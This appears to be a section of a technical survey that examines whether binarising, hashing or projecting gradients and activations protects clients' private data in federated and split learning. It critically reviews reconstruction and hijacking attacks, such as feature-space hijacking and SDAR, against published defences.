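There is a mathematical reason to expect some protection from compression. Mutual information, written $I(X;M)$, is the average number of bits by which seeing a message $M$ reduces the uncertainty about the private data $X$. It is zero if the two are independent. In federated learning, the client computes a gradient $G$ from $X$, compresses it into $M$, and sends $M$ to the server, which produces a reconstruction $\hat X$. Each step uses only the result of the previous one, apart from randomness and general knowledge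 that are independent of this client's data. The data-processing inequality then states that

$$I(X;\hat X) \;\le\; I(X;M) \;\le\; I(X;G).$$

Compression can lose information about $X$ but not add any, so the server cannot learn more from a compressed gradient than from the full one. $I(X;M)$ also cannot exceed the number of bits in the message $M$.

The inequality also applies to the attacker's processing. A sharpening network or an image generator supplies general knowledge of photographs, which helps the attacker interpret the information in the message, but it adds no information about the client's photograph.

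However, the inequality doesn't set a minimum for how much information compression removes. The two sides may be equal or nearly equal, as when Ovi and colleagues converted their 8- and 16-bit gradients back and recovered the image with negligible noise. The inequality also doesn't guarantee that a given attack will do worse on compressed gradients. On ResNet20, Wu and colleagues' learned attack had an error of 0.018 with the full gradient and 0.013 with its signs. An ideal attack would do at least as well with the full gradient, since it could compute the signs from it, so the learned attack was evidently far from ideal. The signs probably helped because they all have the same size, which makes them easier inputs for a neural network than raw gradient entries that differ by orders of magnitude.

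Mutual information also counts all bits alike, so a compressor could remove thousands of bits of image texture and leave intact the single bit that indicates whether a patient has a disease. Because mutual information is an average, a compressor could also protect typical clients well while exposing an unusual one. A client that uses the same photograph in 100 rounds sends 100 compressed gradients computed at different weights, and the limit on the total information they reveal is 100 times the limit for one.

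Yue and colleagues conjecture that when a method has no guarantee for the data's attributes, an adversary can always find an attack that works unless the mutual information between gradient and data is close to zero. Their experiments support this for image classifiers, but it cannot hold for every kind of message. A message encrypted with a public key completely determines its contents, so the mutual information is as large as it can be, yet nobody without the private key can feasibly read it. Hiding information from any practical attacker is therefore possible in principle, but encryption relies on a mathematical problem that people have good reason to think is hard, and rounding a gradient or taking its signs does not.

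## Does binarising activations protect the data in split learning?

A split-learning client sends a separate row of activations for every example, so it cannot hide an example by averaging it with others. Any protection has to come from what the client's layers and the compressor remove from that row. In 2022, Pham and colleagues proposed a client that keeps only the signs of the activations, and reported that it leaked less than ordinary split learning with almost no loss of accuracy. Their accuracy results are convincing for small images, but their privacy results are much weaker because they scored the activations as pictures and never trained a decoder to reconstruct the inputs from them.

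### A client that works in signs

In most of the experiments, the client holds only the network's first convolutional layer. This layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, over the image. Each kernel produces a feature map (or channel), a grid of numbers that shows how strongly each part of the image matches the kernel. For each batch, the client binarises its kernels and applies them to the images. It normalises each feature map over the batch by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread, then sends the signs of the results to the server with the labels. The server treats the signs as ordinary numbers, runs its own layers at full precision, and returns a full-precision gradient, which the client trains on as in the earlier single-neuron example.

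Because of the normalisation, each sign records whether the kernel's response at one position is above or below a threshold, usually near the average response.

Binary arithmetic is fast because a processor can store values of +1 and −1 as bits, compare 64 pairs at once and count the matches. The product of two such values is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so with $n$ pairs and $c$ matches, the sum of the products is $2c-n$. For (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 1, −1), three of the four pairs match, so the sum is 2. Pham and colleagues found that a single convolution done this way ran up to 7 times faster than the ordinary version on a powerful server, and up to 17.5 times faster on laptops and phones.

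This method needs binary inputs as well as binary weights. The first layer receives ordinary pixel values, so a client with only that layer would gain less. The client could split each pixel into its eight bits and process them separately, but that takes about eight times as many operations.

Binarising weights and activations reduces memory and bandwidth 32-fold in theory. The CIFAR-10 client has 64 kernels of 3 × 3 weights for each of three colours, so it saves little memory: its 1,728 weights shrink from about 7 KB to 216 bytes, and only after training. The saving on uploads matters more. If each feature map is as large as the image, the client would send 262 KB per picture at full precision and 8 KB as signs. The raw picture takes 3 KB, so even the binary message is larger than the image. During training, the server also returns 262 KB of gradients per picture.

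### Accuracy with a binary client

Pham and colleagues compared three versions of each network. One was at full precision, one had a binary client and a full-precision server, and one was binary throughout except for its first and last layers. They used LeNet-5 for MNIST and a small VGG network, a plain chain of convolutions, for the other three datasets, which include SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

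| Dataset | Full precision | Binary client only | Almost everything binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.9% | 90.2% | 82.8% |
| SVHN | 90.4% | 90.0% | 72.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.8% | 83.6% | 70.5% |

Reducing the activations at the cut to their signs lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points when the server's layers kept full precision. The CIFAR-10 baseline is modest, partly because Pham and colleagues trained without data augmentation, which enlarges a dataset with altered copies of its images. By comparison, the ResNet-18 in the pruning experiments of Huang, Gupta and colleagues reached 93.4%. A stronger network might lose more accuracy with a binary first layer because it makes better use of fine detail.

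Giving the client more layers can lower or raise accuracy, depending on where the layers come from. When Pham and colleagues moved the second convolution from the server to the client and binarised it, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 83.6% to 81.6%, and moving the third reduced it to 81.1%. When they left the server's part alone and gave the client extra copies of its first convolution, accuracy rose to 84.7% with two client layers and 86.0% with three. Both results exceed the full-precision network's 83.8%, but they come from deeper networks. Pham and colleagues did not train a full-precision network of the same depth, so the gain isn't evidence that binarisation improves accuracy.

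Two later experiments suggest how far the small-image results extend. In *Quantized-TinyLLaVA*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) split a model that answers questions about pictures, built around a 270-million-parameter language model. With one bit per activation, their best quantiser kept 95.2% of the uncompressed model's overall score across five benchmarks, and another kept 78.5%. They judged the loss at one bit too large and recommended two bits.

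Low precision also harms accuracy more on some kinds of image than on others. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, reduced the weights and activations of trained ResNet-50 classifiers to 4 bits. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.4% on faces, but from 96.7% to 18.1% on irises, where a network depends on fine texture. Retuning the quantiser's scales and rounding brought an iris classifier back to within three points of full precision. Pham and colleagues train with the signs in place from the start, which should also help preserve accuracy.

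### Scoring feature maps as pictures

To measure leakage, Pham and colleagues treated each feature map as an image, compared it with the raw input, and averaged the scores over all the maps. They used SSIM and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero if they are the same. A safer message should have a high KL divergence and a low SSIM.

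Binarisation raised the KL divergence from 1.5 to 3.7 on MNIST, from 1.8 to 3.3 on Fashion-MNIST, from 1.1 to 2.6 on SVHN and from 0.9 to 2.4 on CIFAR-10. It did not change the SSIM, which was 0.2 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other three datasets. Pham and colleagues concluded that binarisation destroys colour but keeps part of the image's shape.

Neither score measures what an attacker can work out from the activations. A photographic negative has a poor SSIM against the original, but anyone who knows it is a negative can undo it. A map with only two values will differ statistically from a photograph with hundreds of brightness levels, whether or not the photograph can be recovered from it. The lack of colour in a single feature map does not show that colour information is lost either. Each map is greyscale even at full precision, but if one kernel responds to red and another to blue, their maps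 together record the colour.

The undefended network's feature maps also had an SSIM of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, so ordinary split learning would look safe by this score. Yet Liu and Zhu reconstructed faces with an SSIM of 0.96 from full-precision activations much deeper in a network than Pham and colleagues' first layer. Since activations known to leak get the same low score, the score cannot show that binary activations do not leak.

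### The leak loss

Pham and colleagues also trained the client to make its activations look less like the input. The client adds a leak loss $E_2$, which penalises similarity between the two, to the usual classification loss $E_1$:

$$E = \lambda E_1 + (1-\lambda) E_2 .$$

The server supplies the gradient of $E_1$ as usual. The client has both the input and the activations, so it can compute $E_2$ and its gradient on its own. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and privacy. Pham and colleagues used SSIM as the penalty, whereas earlier work had used distance correlation, a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only for independent variables.

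The penalty hardly affected accuracy, which was 99.1% on MNIST and 83.8% on CIFAR-10 with a binary client. The SSIM on MNIST fell from 0.2 to 0.1, which Pham and colleagues describe as a reduction of up to 50%. The scores are rounded to one decimal place, so the true reduction could be much smaller or larger. The KL divergence rose from 2.4 to 2.9 on CIFAR-10 but fell from 3.7 to 3.1 on MNIST, so by that score the MNIST client leaked more after training against leakage. The distance correlation on MNIST was still 0.5 with both binarisation and the leak loss, well above the value of zero required for independence.

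The way the penalty worked is also a reason for doubt. Pham and colleagues noticed that some of the client's kernels had become zero, which makes their feature maps blank and lowers the average similarity. If half the maps go blank and the rest stay the same, the average SSIM falls by roughly half, but an attacker who uses all the maps together may lose very little.

Putting more binary layers on the client improved the scores slightly. On CIFAR-10, moving two more convolutions from the server lowered the SSIM from 0.12 to 0.05, while adding two copies of the first layer lowered it to 0.09. Each extra layer also adds computation on the client. Pham and colleagues recommended two client layers, the second a copy of the first, as the best balance of accuracy and privacy.

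### Counting the signs

With 64 kernels and feature maps as large as the image, the binary client sends 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 one-bit signs, 2.7 times the 24,576 bits of a raw CIFAR-10 image. Each colour value away from the edges contributes to 576 of those signs, because each of the 64 kernels is 3 × 3 and covers it from nine positions.

From each sign, the server learns which side of a threshold a weighted sum of pixels falls on. For example, if two neighbouring pixels have brightness 0.9 and 0.3, a kernel (1, 1) with a threshold of 1 gives a positive sign because their sum is 1.2, and a kernel (1, −1) with a threshold of 0 gives a positive sign because their difference is 0.6. These two bits show that the brightnesses sum to more than 1 and that the first pixel is brighter. Other kernels, and overlapping patches that contain the same pixels, narrow the possible values further. If every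 threshold were zero, the server could not distinguish an image from a copy at half the brightness, because their signs would be identical.

Many networks follow a convolution with 2 × 2 pooling, which merges each block of four neighbouring values into one. If the client pools before sending, 16,384 signs remain, two thirds of the raw image's bits. Pham and colleagues do not state which count applies. They say the CIFAR-10 client holds the first convolution, and VGG networks usually have at least two convolutions before the first pooling layer, so the larger count is more likely. They also took their leakage scores before pooling, to isolate its effect. LeNet-5, the MNIST network, usually pools right after the first convolution.

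Even the smaller count leaves room for a good reconstruction, since an exact copy of a CIFAR-10 image needs only about 9,000 bits.

The signs are partly redundant, which reduces what they can reveal. Binary kernels have few possible patterns, and Pham and colleagues found that 42 of the 64 kernels were duplicates in a variant with 2 × 2 kernels. They welcomed this because a client can skip the repeated work. If 22 distinct kernels remain, their maps contain about 22,500 bits, more than twice what an exact copy needs. Duplicate kernels may not be entirely redundant, because normalisation can give two identical kernels different thresholds. Two thresholds would place the same response in one of three ranges instead of two.

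The signs of neighbouring positions are also correlated, so the information content is lower than any of these counts. Measuring how much of the image can still be recovered requires running an attack.

### What decoders recover

The usual test is to train a decoder on auxiliary data, as *Enhancing Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Differentially Private Split Learning* (2023) describes for split learning. The procedure needs no changes for binarised activations, because a decoder can take ones and minus ones as input. Pham and colleagues did not run this attack, although it is the obvious one for the honest-but-curious server they assumed.

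One obstacle is that the server in plain split learning does not have the client's layers. But when there are several clients, the original protocol has them take turns, and each passes its updated layers to the next. A server that controls one client can therefore get the layers it needs. SplitFed uses a second server to average the clients' layers, so the server that receives the smashed data does not have them either. It can still get them if it controls a client or if the second server shares them.

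Direct evidence about decoding binary activations dates from well before split learning became popular. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained decoders on the layers of AlexNet, an image classifier. They then kept only the sign of each activation and gave all non-zero entries the same magnitude, chosen to preserve the vector's norm. Because AlexNet's activations are never negative before the last layer, this leaves only which neurons were active and one number for the overall scale.

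In the first two fully connected layers, binarisation hardly changed the reconstructions. Dosovitskiy and Brox concluded that in the first of these, virtually all the information about the image is in the pattern of active neurons. That layer has 4,096 neurons, so a 4,096-bit message was enough to recover the colours and rough positions of objects in an image of more than 1.2 million bits. The reconstructions were blurry, but about as blurry as those from the exact values. Dosovitskiy and Brox used decoders trained on exact activations. An attacker would retrain the decoder on binary activations and could do better, especially for earlier layers, where the exact values mattered more.

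*Efficient Representation of Natural Image Patches* (2022) also trained a decoder on a binary code for small pieces of photographs. The decoded images preserved brightness, colour and outlines. This is weaker evidence about split learning, because the code was designed to represent images efficiently, while a classifier's layers learn only to separate classes. But it does show that reducing values to their signs does not by itself prevent a decoder from recovering colour.

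Liu and Zhu's 2026 experiment is closer to split learning, but it did not go below 3 bits. They quantised a ResNet-50 trained on 64 by 64 pixel images of faces and reconstructed individual inputs from the activations at two points in the network. The ranges cover two settings of the training procedure.

| Cut | Precision | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Full | 25.5 dB | 0.96 | 0.10 |
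| Earlier | 3 bits | 24.2 dB | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| Deeper | Full | 16.0 dB | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Deeper | 3 bits | 15.6–16.0 dB | 0.56–0.61 | 0.28–0.32 |

Going from 32 bits to 3 made every reconstruction slightly worse. Moving the cut deeper made a far larger difference, about 9 dB. At the deeper cut, the training setting also mattered more than the step from 3.5 bits to 3. With palmprints, reconstructions from 3-bit activations at a very early cut still showed blurred palm lines, while at deeper cuts even full-precision activations mostly gave the outline of the hand. On this evidence, a client with one convolutional layer cuts the network at about the worst place for privacy. Pham and colleagues' client uses one bit, which is much coarser than three, so these figures do not apply to it directly.

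Rounding can also block an attack that relies on gradients, even when it removes very little information, as with 8-bit integers. Liu and Zhu ran such an attack on 8-bit classifiers and found that the gradient was zero for one network and unavailable for the other. Binarising activations would block a gradient-based search through the client's layers in the same way. But an attacker can get around this with the straight-through estimator, which the client itself uses for training, or with a decoder, which doesn't need that gradient.

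The choice of quantiser can matter as much as the number of bits. Guo and colleagues trained decoders to reconstruct images from the activations of their picture-answering model, using 5,000 images, a fifth held out for validation. One of their quantisers, RD-FSQ, clips extreme values, scales the rest linearly and rounds them. The other, adapted from a method for compressing model weights, gives every small block of activations its own range. Reconstructions from the second kept as much fine detail as those from uncompressed activations, while those from RD-FSQ were heavily blurred.

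At 2 bits, the block-wise method sends about a third more data because it also sends each block's range, and this may explain part of the gap. The evidence for RD-FSQ is one example picture and a higher validation loss, and Guo and colleagues do not state how many bits the attacked activations had. They trained their decoder on only 4,000 images. An attacker with the client's layers can make a training pair from every photograph it has, so a better decoder might sharpen the blurred result.

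### Hijacking the client's layers

Unlike an honest-but-curious server, a malicious server does not need a copy of the client's layers, because it can use the training process to replace them with layers it can invert. *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) calls this the feature-space hijacking attack. It works because the client updates its layers with whatever gradient the server returns.

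The server needs unlabelled auxiliary data $u$ of the same kind as the private data, but it does not need to know the client's architecture, weights or task. It trains three networks of its own. The pilot $\tilde f$ turns an input into activations of the same shape as the client's, and the decoder $D$ turns those activations back into the input. The discriminator $A$ receives activations and estimates the probability that they came from the pilot and not from the client. In each training step:

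1. The server trains the pilot and the decoder together on its auxiliary data, to minimise $\|D(\tilde f(u))-u\|^2$. It can then invert its own pilot.
2. The client sends its smashed data $f(x)$ as usual, and the server trains the discriminator to tell $f(x)$ from $\tilde f(u)$.
3. Instead of the gradient of the classification loss, the server returns the gradient of $\log(1-A(f(x)))$. By following it, the client changes its layers so that the discriminator mistakes their output for the pilot's.
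4. Once the two kinds of activations overlap, the server applies its decoder to the client's data, and $D(f(x))$ approximates $x$.

Pasquini and colleagues recovered accurate copies of handwritten digits and clothing pictures within about 1,000 steps, and of celebrity faces within about 3,000. They tried clients of four depths, and depth affected how long the attack took but barely changed the final error. The auxiliary data did not have to match the private data closely. The attack on one collection of faces worked almost as well when the auxiliary data came from another, and the server could reconstruct a digit even when it had no examples of it.

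In 2022 Pham and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST against ordinary split learning and against their binary client. They then gave the reconstructed images to a classifier, reasoning that it should still recognise the digit in a good one.

| Client layers | Client | Model accuracy during the attack | Reconstructed digits classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Full precision | 97% | 71% |
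| One | Binary | 94% | 10% |
| Two | Full precision | 98% | 96% |
| Two | Binary | 95% | 64% |

With one client layer, the binary client reduced the classifier's accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing among ten digits. With two, the classifier still correctly identified almost two thirds of the digits. This conflicts with Pham and colleagues' advice, based on the picture scores, to use two client layers. One layer was also much safer against a hijacking server, probably because a second layer gives the server more to reshape.

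The 10% result may be due more to the attack than to the signs. Even against the full-precision client with one layer, the attack made only 71% of the digits readable, although Pasquini and colleagues had found good reconstructions at every depth. Pham and colleagues describe a server that mixes the hijacking gradient with the true one to keep the model useful, whereas the original attack sends only the hijacking gradient. Mixing them gives the server less control over the client.

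More importantly, Pham and colleagues kept the attacker's networks as Pasquini and colleagues had designed them, for real-valued activations. A binary client's activations are all exactly +1 or −1, while an unmodified pilot produces decimals. The discriminator can therefore easily recognise the client's data, however well the client imitates the pilot, and its gradient gives little useful direction. An attacker who knows about the defence would add a sign function to the end of the pilot and train it with the straight-through estimator. Both networks would then produce binary activations, and the decoder would learn to reconstruct inputs from them. Pham and colleagues did not test this version, so the fall from 71% to 10% is an upper limit on the protection that signs provide here.

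The reported reconstruction error does not help decide the matter, since it is 0.7 in all four cases, whether the classifier read 96% of the digits or 10%. If Pham and colleagues used the same scale as Pasquini and colleagues, with pixels from −1 to 1, an error of 0.7 would be worse than that of an all-black picture, which is about 0.45 on MNIST. That is hard to reconcile with the classifier reading 96% of the reconstructed digits.

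A malicious server can also cancel a leak loss. Pasquini and colleagues showed this for the distance-correlation penalty. The penalty slowed the attack only when the client weighted it so heavily that the model could no longer learn its task, and multiplying the hijacking loss by 25 overcame even those weights. The leak loss of Pham and colleagues has the same form. If the client sets $\lambda$ to 0.2, the leak loss has four times the weight of the server's loss, and the server can restore the balance by multiplying its gradients by four. Clipping the incoming gradients would limit this but also slow honest training.

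A hijacking attack can infer a single attribute without reconstructing the whole image. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced the decoder with a simple classifier trained to predict gender, the attack inferred the gender of people in private photographs with more than 90% accuracy, in fewer steps than full reconstruction takes. An attribute with two values can be encoded in one bit, and the binary CIFAR-10 client sends at least 16,384 bits per image. Pham and colleagues tested only reconstruction, not attribute inference.

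They suggest that clients could notice the attack because it lowers the model's accuracy more when the client is binary, from 99% to 94% with one layer. Clients can rarely measure this drop themselves, because they do not have the server's part of the network and rely on the server to report the accuracy. Pasquini and colleagues point out that even when clients compute the loss themselves, the server can train a second, legitimate-looking network and use its outputs to keep that loss low.

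Noise added during the client's training does not stop the attack either. In *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning*, Gawron and Stubbings (2022) had the client train with an off-the-shelf differentially private optimiser. The attack still reconstructed the private data with low error at every privacy level they set. Reducing the number of activations helped somewhat.

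The server can hijack the client only during training because, as Khan and Michalas note, predictions require no gradients or model updates. But if the attack succeeds before training ends, the client keeps using the layers that the server shaped, and the server can decode the input to every prediction the client makes.

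## Do shorter codes protect better than binarised activations?

Pham and colleagues' binary client reduces each activation to one bit, but it probably still sends 65,536 bits for a small picture, which is more than the picture itself contains. A defence can also send fewer values. No attack can recover a whole photograph from a four-bit message, so the remaining questions at that length are how accurate the model is and what those bits reveal.

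### Hashing an embedding to a few bits

HashVFL, which Qiu and colleagues designed in 2022 for vertical federated learning, uses the shortest messages of any design covered here. Each party turns its embedding into a short string of signs, called a hash code, and sends only that. In most of the experiments, two parties each hold half of every record, such as half of a picture.

As in the binary client, the hashing layer normalises each entry over the batch and takes its sign. Suppose the embedding is (0.6, −0.3, 0.1, −0.05) and the batch averages are (0.7, −0.4, 0, −0.1). The code is (−1, 1, 1, 1), because only the first entry is below its average. Normalising keeps each bit informative, since a bit with the same value for every record would give the server no information. Without normalisation, 4-bit accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.8% to 60.4%, and on three two-class tasks it fell to about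 50%, which is chance.

For training, the party uses the straight-through estimator and passes the server's gradient through the sign unchanged, without the cut-off at ±1 that Pham and colleagues apply. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal L = \mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\mathrm{top}}(H),\,y\big) + \big(1-\cos(H, o_y)\big).$$

CE is the usual classification loss, $H$ is the code, $f_{\mathrm{top}}$ is the server's network, and $o_y$ is a random string of signs fixed in advance for class $y$. If $o_y$ is (1, 1, 1, 1), the code above has a cosine of 0.5 with it, so the second term adds 0.5 to the loss. The second term pulls all records of a class towards one code and makes the parties' codes for the same record agree.

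The table gives accuracy by code length, in bits per party.

| Dataset | No hashing | 4 bits | 8 bits | 16 bits | 32 bits | 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.99% | 97.75% | 98.34% | 98.42% | 98.59% | 98.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.22% | 70.83% | 73.65% | 74.96% | 76.14% | 75.03% |
| Facial expressions | 55.93% | 52.73% | 54.50% | 55.00% | 55.66% | 55.61% |
| Film reviews | 73.64% | 68.59% | 72.10% | 72.66% | 73.10% | 73.59% |

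Four bits are just enough to give each of ten classes its own code, and they reduced accuracy by about 1 to 5 points. With 32 bits, the drop was below one point on all four datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, 8-bit codes reduced accuracy by about 10 points from a baseline of only about 34%, while 32-bit and 64-bit codes reduced it by less than one.

Qiu and colleagues also report that hashing raised accuracy in predicting company bankruptcies from 50.3% to 69.3%. They had balanced the two classes, so the model without hashing did little better than chance. That model received a single number from each party, and the gain mainly shows that it had failed to train.

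### What a collision hides

Qiu and colleagues claim that even an attacker who knows the party's network cannot reconstruct a specific record from its code. They argue that the sign function discards a lot of information and that the code is too short to give every record its own value.

The argument from length is sound for very short codes. There are only 16 different 4-bit codes, so an average of 625 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures share each one. When two records have the same code, an attacker cannot tell from the code which of them produced it.

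However, an attacker may not need to know which. Suppose that the patients who share a code are 61, 63 and 65 years old. An attacker who guesses 63 is never more than two years out. In general, the lowest average squared error that an attacker can reach from a code $h$ is

$$\min_{\hat x}\; \mathbb E\,\|x-\hat x(h)\|^2 \;=\; \mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid h)\big],$$

the spread of the records within a group. The number of records in the group does not appear in the formula. A million near-identical records protect each other very little.

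Some formal bounds on reconstruction do not limit an attacker who always guesses the typical member of a group. *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (2022) derives a lower bound on the error of unbiased attacks, whose guesses average out to the true input. It also notes that many real attacks use prior knowledge, such as the smoothness of images or the distribution of the training data. An attacker who guesses the typical member is deliberately biased, so the bound does not apply.

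The word "hashing" may also suggest more protection than HashVFL provides. A cryptographic hash such as MD5 gives similar records unrelated outputs, whereas HashVFL gives them similar codes. For signs taken against random planes, the probability that two vectors agree on a bit is $1-\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. If two 32-bit codes differ in three places, the vectors are probably about 17 degrees apart. HashVFL learns its planes instead of drawing them at random, so the formula is only a guide, but the server can still see which records are alike. If it knows one member of a group, perhaps a customer who defaulted on a loan, it learns something about the others.

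The codes also reveal labels. Qiu and colleagues measured how accurately an attacker who had a party's network could infer a record's label. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 95.1% with the full embedding to 85.2% with a 16-bit code. On CIFAR-10, it hardly changed, falling from 70.1% to 69.9%.

Longer codes weaken the argument from collisions. There are 65,536 16-bit codes, more than the 60,000 training images in MNIST, and over four billion 32-bit codes. At these lengths, records collide only because training pulls each class together, which it may do imperfectly. A party also sends a new code for each record in every pass over the data. Over the 30 passes in these experiments, a server that kept every 4-bit code would have 120 bits about each record, though many would be redundant.

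### A search for the wrong target

The reconstruction test gives the attacker the party's network $f$ and searches for an input $\tilde x$ that minimises

$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(\tilde x),\,o_y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\tilde x),$$

where TV is the smoothness penalty used in gradient inversion. After 3,000 steps for each class, the MNIST results showed nothing recognisable at 4, 8 or 16 bits.

The target $o_y$ is the class's preset code, not one produced by a real record, so the search looks for one typical image per class and cannot test whether a particular record leaks. The search also penalises any output that isn't exactly ±1, although HashVFL never pushes values towards ±1 before taking their sign. If the target is 1, a true record with an output of 0.1 has the correct sign but still incurs a squared error of 0.81. The results looked the same at every code length, although a 16-bit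 code can hold four times as much information as a 4-bit one. This suggests that the search was failing for reasons unrelated to the codes.

The similarity scores are hard to interpret too. Qiu and colleagues report a very low SSIM, between 0.02 and 0.09, but a distance correlation between 0.85 and 0.90, where zero means independence. They count both as signs of safety, although the high distance correlation on its face suggests strong dependence. That value may mean little, because distance correlation tends to be high when there are few samples of high-dimensional data. A decoder would be a better test, and the attacker would need only auxiliary pictures to train one because it already has the party's network.

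### SDAR trains a stand-in for the client

In plain split learning the server does not have the client's layers, which makes it harder to train a decoder. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, showed how an honest-but-curious server can get round this. Their attack, SDAR, trains a stand-in for those layers. The server needs labelled auxiliary data from the same domain. After each ordinary training step it does the following:

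1. It freezes its own layers $g$ and trains the stand-in $\tilde f$ so that $g(\tilde f(u))$ classifies auxiliary inputs $u$ correctly. Because $g$ has learned to work with the real client, this pushes $\tilde f$ towards similar activations.
2. It trains a discriminator to tell the client's activations from the stand-in's, and penalises the stand-in whenever the discriminator succeeds.
3. It trains a decoder to recover $u$ from $\tilde f(u)$. A second discriminator penalises the decoder when its reconstructions of the client's data do not look like real images.
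4. It feeds the client's activations to the decoder.

The feature-space hijacking attack also uses a discriminator, but it changes the client's layers to match the server's. SDAR instead changes the server's stand-in to match the client, so the client's training proceeds normally and the client has nothing to detect.

Zhu, Luo and colleagues split CIFAR-10 evenly between the client and the attacker and trained a ResNet-20. The cut's level is the number of the network's building blocks on the client. SDAR's mean squared error was 0.008 at level 4, with 9 layers on the client, and 0.021 at level 7, with 15 layers. PCAT, an earlier passive attack, had errors of 0.024 and 0.057 at the same levels. SDAR's first discriminator matters most. Without it, the error at level 7 rose to 0.058, about the same as guessing the average colour (0.06).

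The attacker needs little knowledge of the client. The attack's error at level 7 was 0.030 when the attacker's dataset was only 5% as large as the client's, and 0.026 when the attacker did not know the design of the client's layers. In the U-shaped variant, the server inferred about 98% of the hidden labels. However, the attacker's data can contain only classes that the client also has.

Tests of the attack also provide evidence about message length. On CIFAR-100, Zhu, Luo and colleagues halved and doubled the number of filters in every layer without changing the depth. The attack's error fell as the networks got wider, because wider layers output more numbers about each picture. Dropout, weight penalties and the distance-correlation penalty did not stop the attack, and they did not test compression.

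### Projecting activations onto fewer numbers

Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues (2026), in *LightSplit*, tested SDAR against a client that sends fewer numbers at full precision. The client multiplies its activation vector $z$, which has $d$ entries, by a fixed random matrix:

$$\tilde z = R^\top z, \qquad \hat z = R\,\tilde z .$$

$R$ has $k$ perpendicular columns of length one, and every client uses the same $R$ throughout training. The client sends the $k$ numbers in $\tilde z$. The server maps them back to $d$ numbers, $\hat z$, and continues as usual. In a variant, the server trains a small network for this step.

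With the example vector (0.6, −0.3, 0.1, −0.05) and the columns (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½), the client sends 0.175 and 0.125. The server reconstructs (0.15, 0.15, 0.025, 0.025), which contains only the averages of the first two and last two entries. No calculation on the two numbers alone can recover the differences within each pair. An attacker who also knows that the entries of a pair are usually similar, for example, can still make a good guess.

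By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, random projection roughly preserves distances and angles, so the server can still separate the classes, but it can also tell which examples are alike.

Cihangiroglu and colleagues also add a compaction loss, which pulls the messages of each class towards their average $\mu_c$:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda \sum_c \frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{i\in S_c} \|\tilde z_i-\mu_c\|^2 ,$$

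where $S_c$ is the set of examples of class $c$ in the batch. The loss aims to remove whatever distinguishes one picture of a cat from another. It has an awkward side effect, because LightSplit uses the U-shaped layout in order to hide labels from the server, and tight clusters make it easier to group examples by label. Cihangiroglu and colleagues leave label leakage out of scope.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 client has 4,096 activations per picture. Accuracy was 87.2% without compression, 83.5% when the activations were compressed to 512 numbers and 82.7% with 128. On CIFAR-100, it was 59.5%, 56.5% and 52.5%. These figures are for the better of the two lifting methods at the deeper of the two cuts, with all clients sharing the same layers. At 32-fold compression (128 numbers), LightSplit keeps more than 95% of the baseline accuracy on only one of the four datasets, clothing pictures, although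 Cihangiroglu and colleagues claim this for compression of up to 32-fold. On CIFAR-100 it keeps 88%.

They calculate that 100 passes over CIFAR-10 would send 152.6 GB across the cut without compression and 4.8 GB with compression to 128 numbers, a 32-fold saving. In the U-shaped layout, though, the server also sends its output to the client's last layer and receives a gradient back. That layer has 5,130 parameters, which fits 512 inputs and ten classes, so these two messages add about 1,024 numbers per picture. Including them reduces the saving to about 7-fold.

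### Projected activations under attack

For the SDAR test, Cihangiroglu and colleagues inserted the projection into both the client and the stand-in, so the attacker knew $R$. They compared the projection with a learned compressor, a trained layer that reduces the number of feature maps. The table gives SDAR's mean squared error on CIFAR-10 with and without access to the labels. Higher numbers mean worse reconstructions.

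| Message | Level 4, labels hidden | Level 4, labels known | Level 7, labels hidden | Level 7, labels known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| Projection, 8× | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| Projection, 32× | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.100 | 0.038 |
| Projection, 32×, with compaction (λ = 0.1) | 0.149 | 0.042 | 0.074 | 0.073 |
| Learned compressor, 8× | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.049 | 0.032 |
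| Learned compressor, 32× | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

Projection alone makes reconstruction worse. At level 4 with 32-fold compression, the error tripled to 0.024 and the SSIM fell from 0.83 to 0.35. But that error is still well below the 0.06 from guessing the average colour, so much of the image can still be recovered.

The largest errors in the table probably overstate the protection. An attacker with an error of 0.100 or 0.149 would have done better to ignore the message, so the attack must have failed. Those two errors fell to 0.038 and 0.042 when the attacker knew the labels. Labels made almost no difference without compression, so a likely explanation is that SDAR's adversarial training is unstable on heavily compressed messages. Cihangiroglu and colleagues do not describe training the stand-in with the compaction loss, whereas Zhu, Luo and colleagues did adapt their stand-in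 to the defence when they tested the distance-correlation penalty.

It is also unclear whether random projection protects better than learned compression. It does by SSIM, scoring 0.35 against 0.67 for learned compression at level 4 with 32-fold compression. But the two are close by squared error at level 4, and the learned compressor leaks less by that measure at level 7 with 8-fold compression and hidden labels. The learned compressor keeps the picture's spatial grid, which may explain why its reconstructions have the right structure even where their colours are off.

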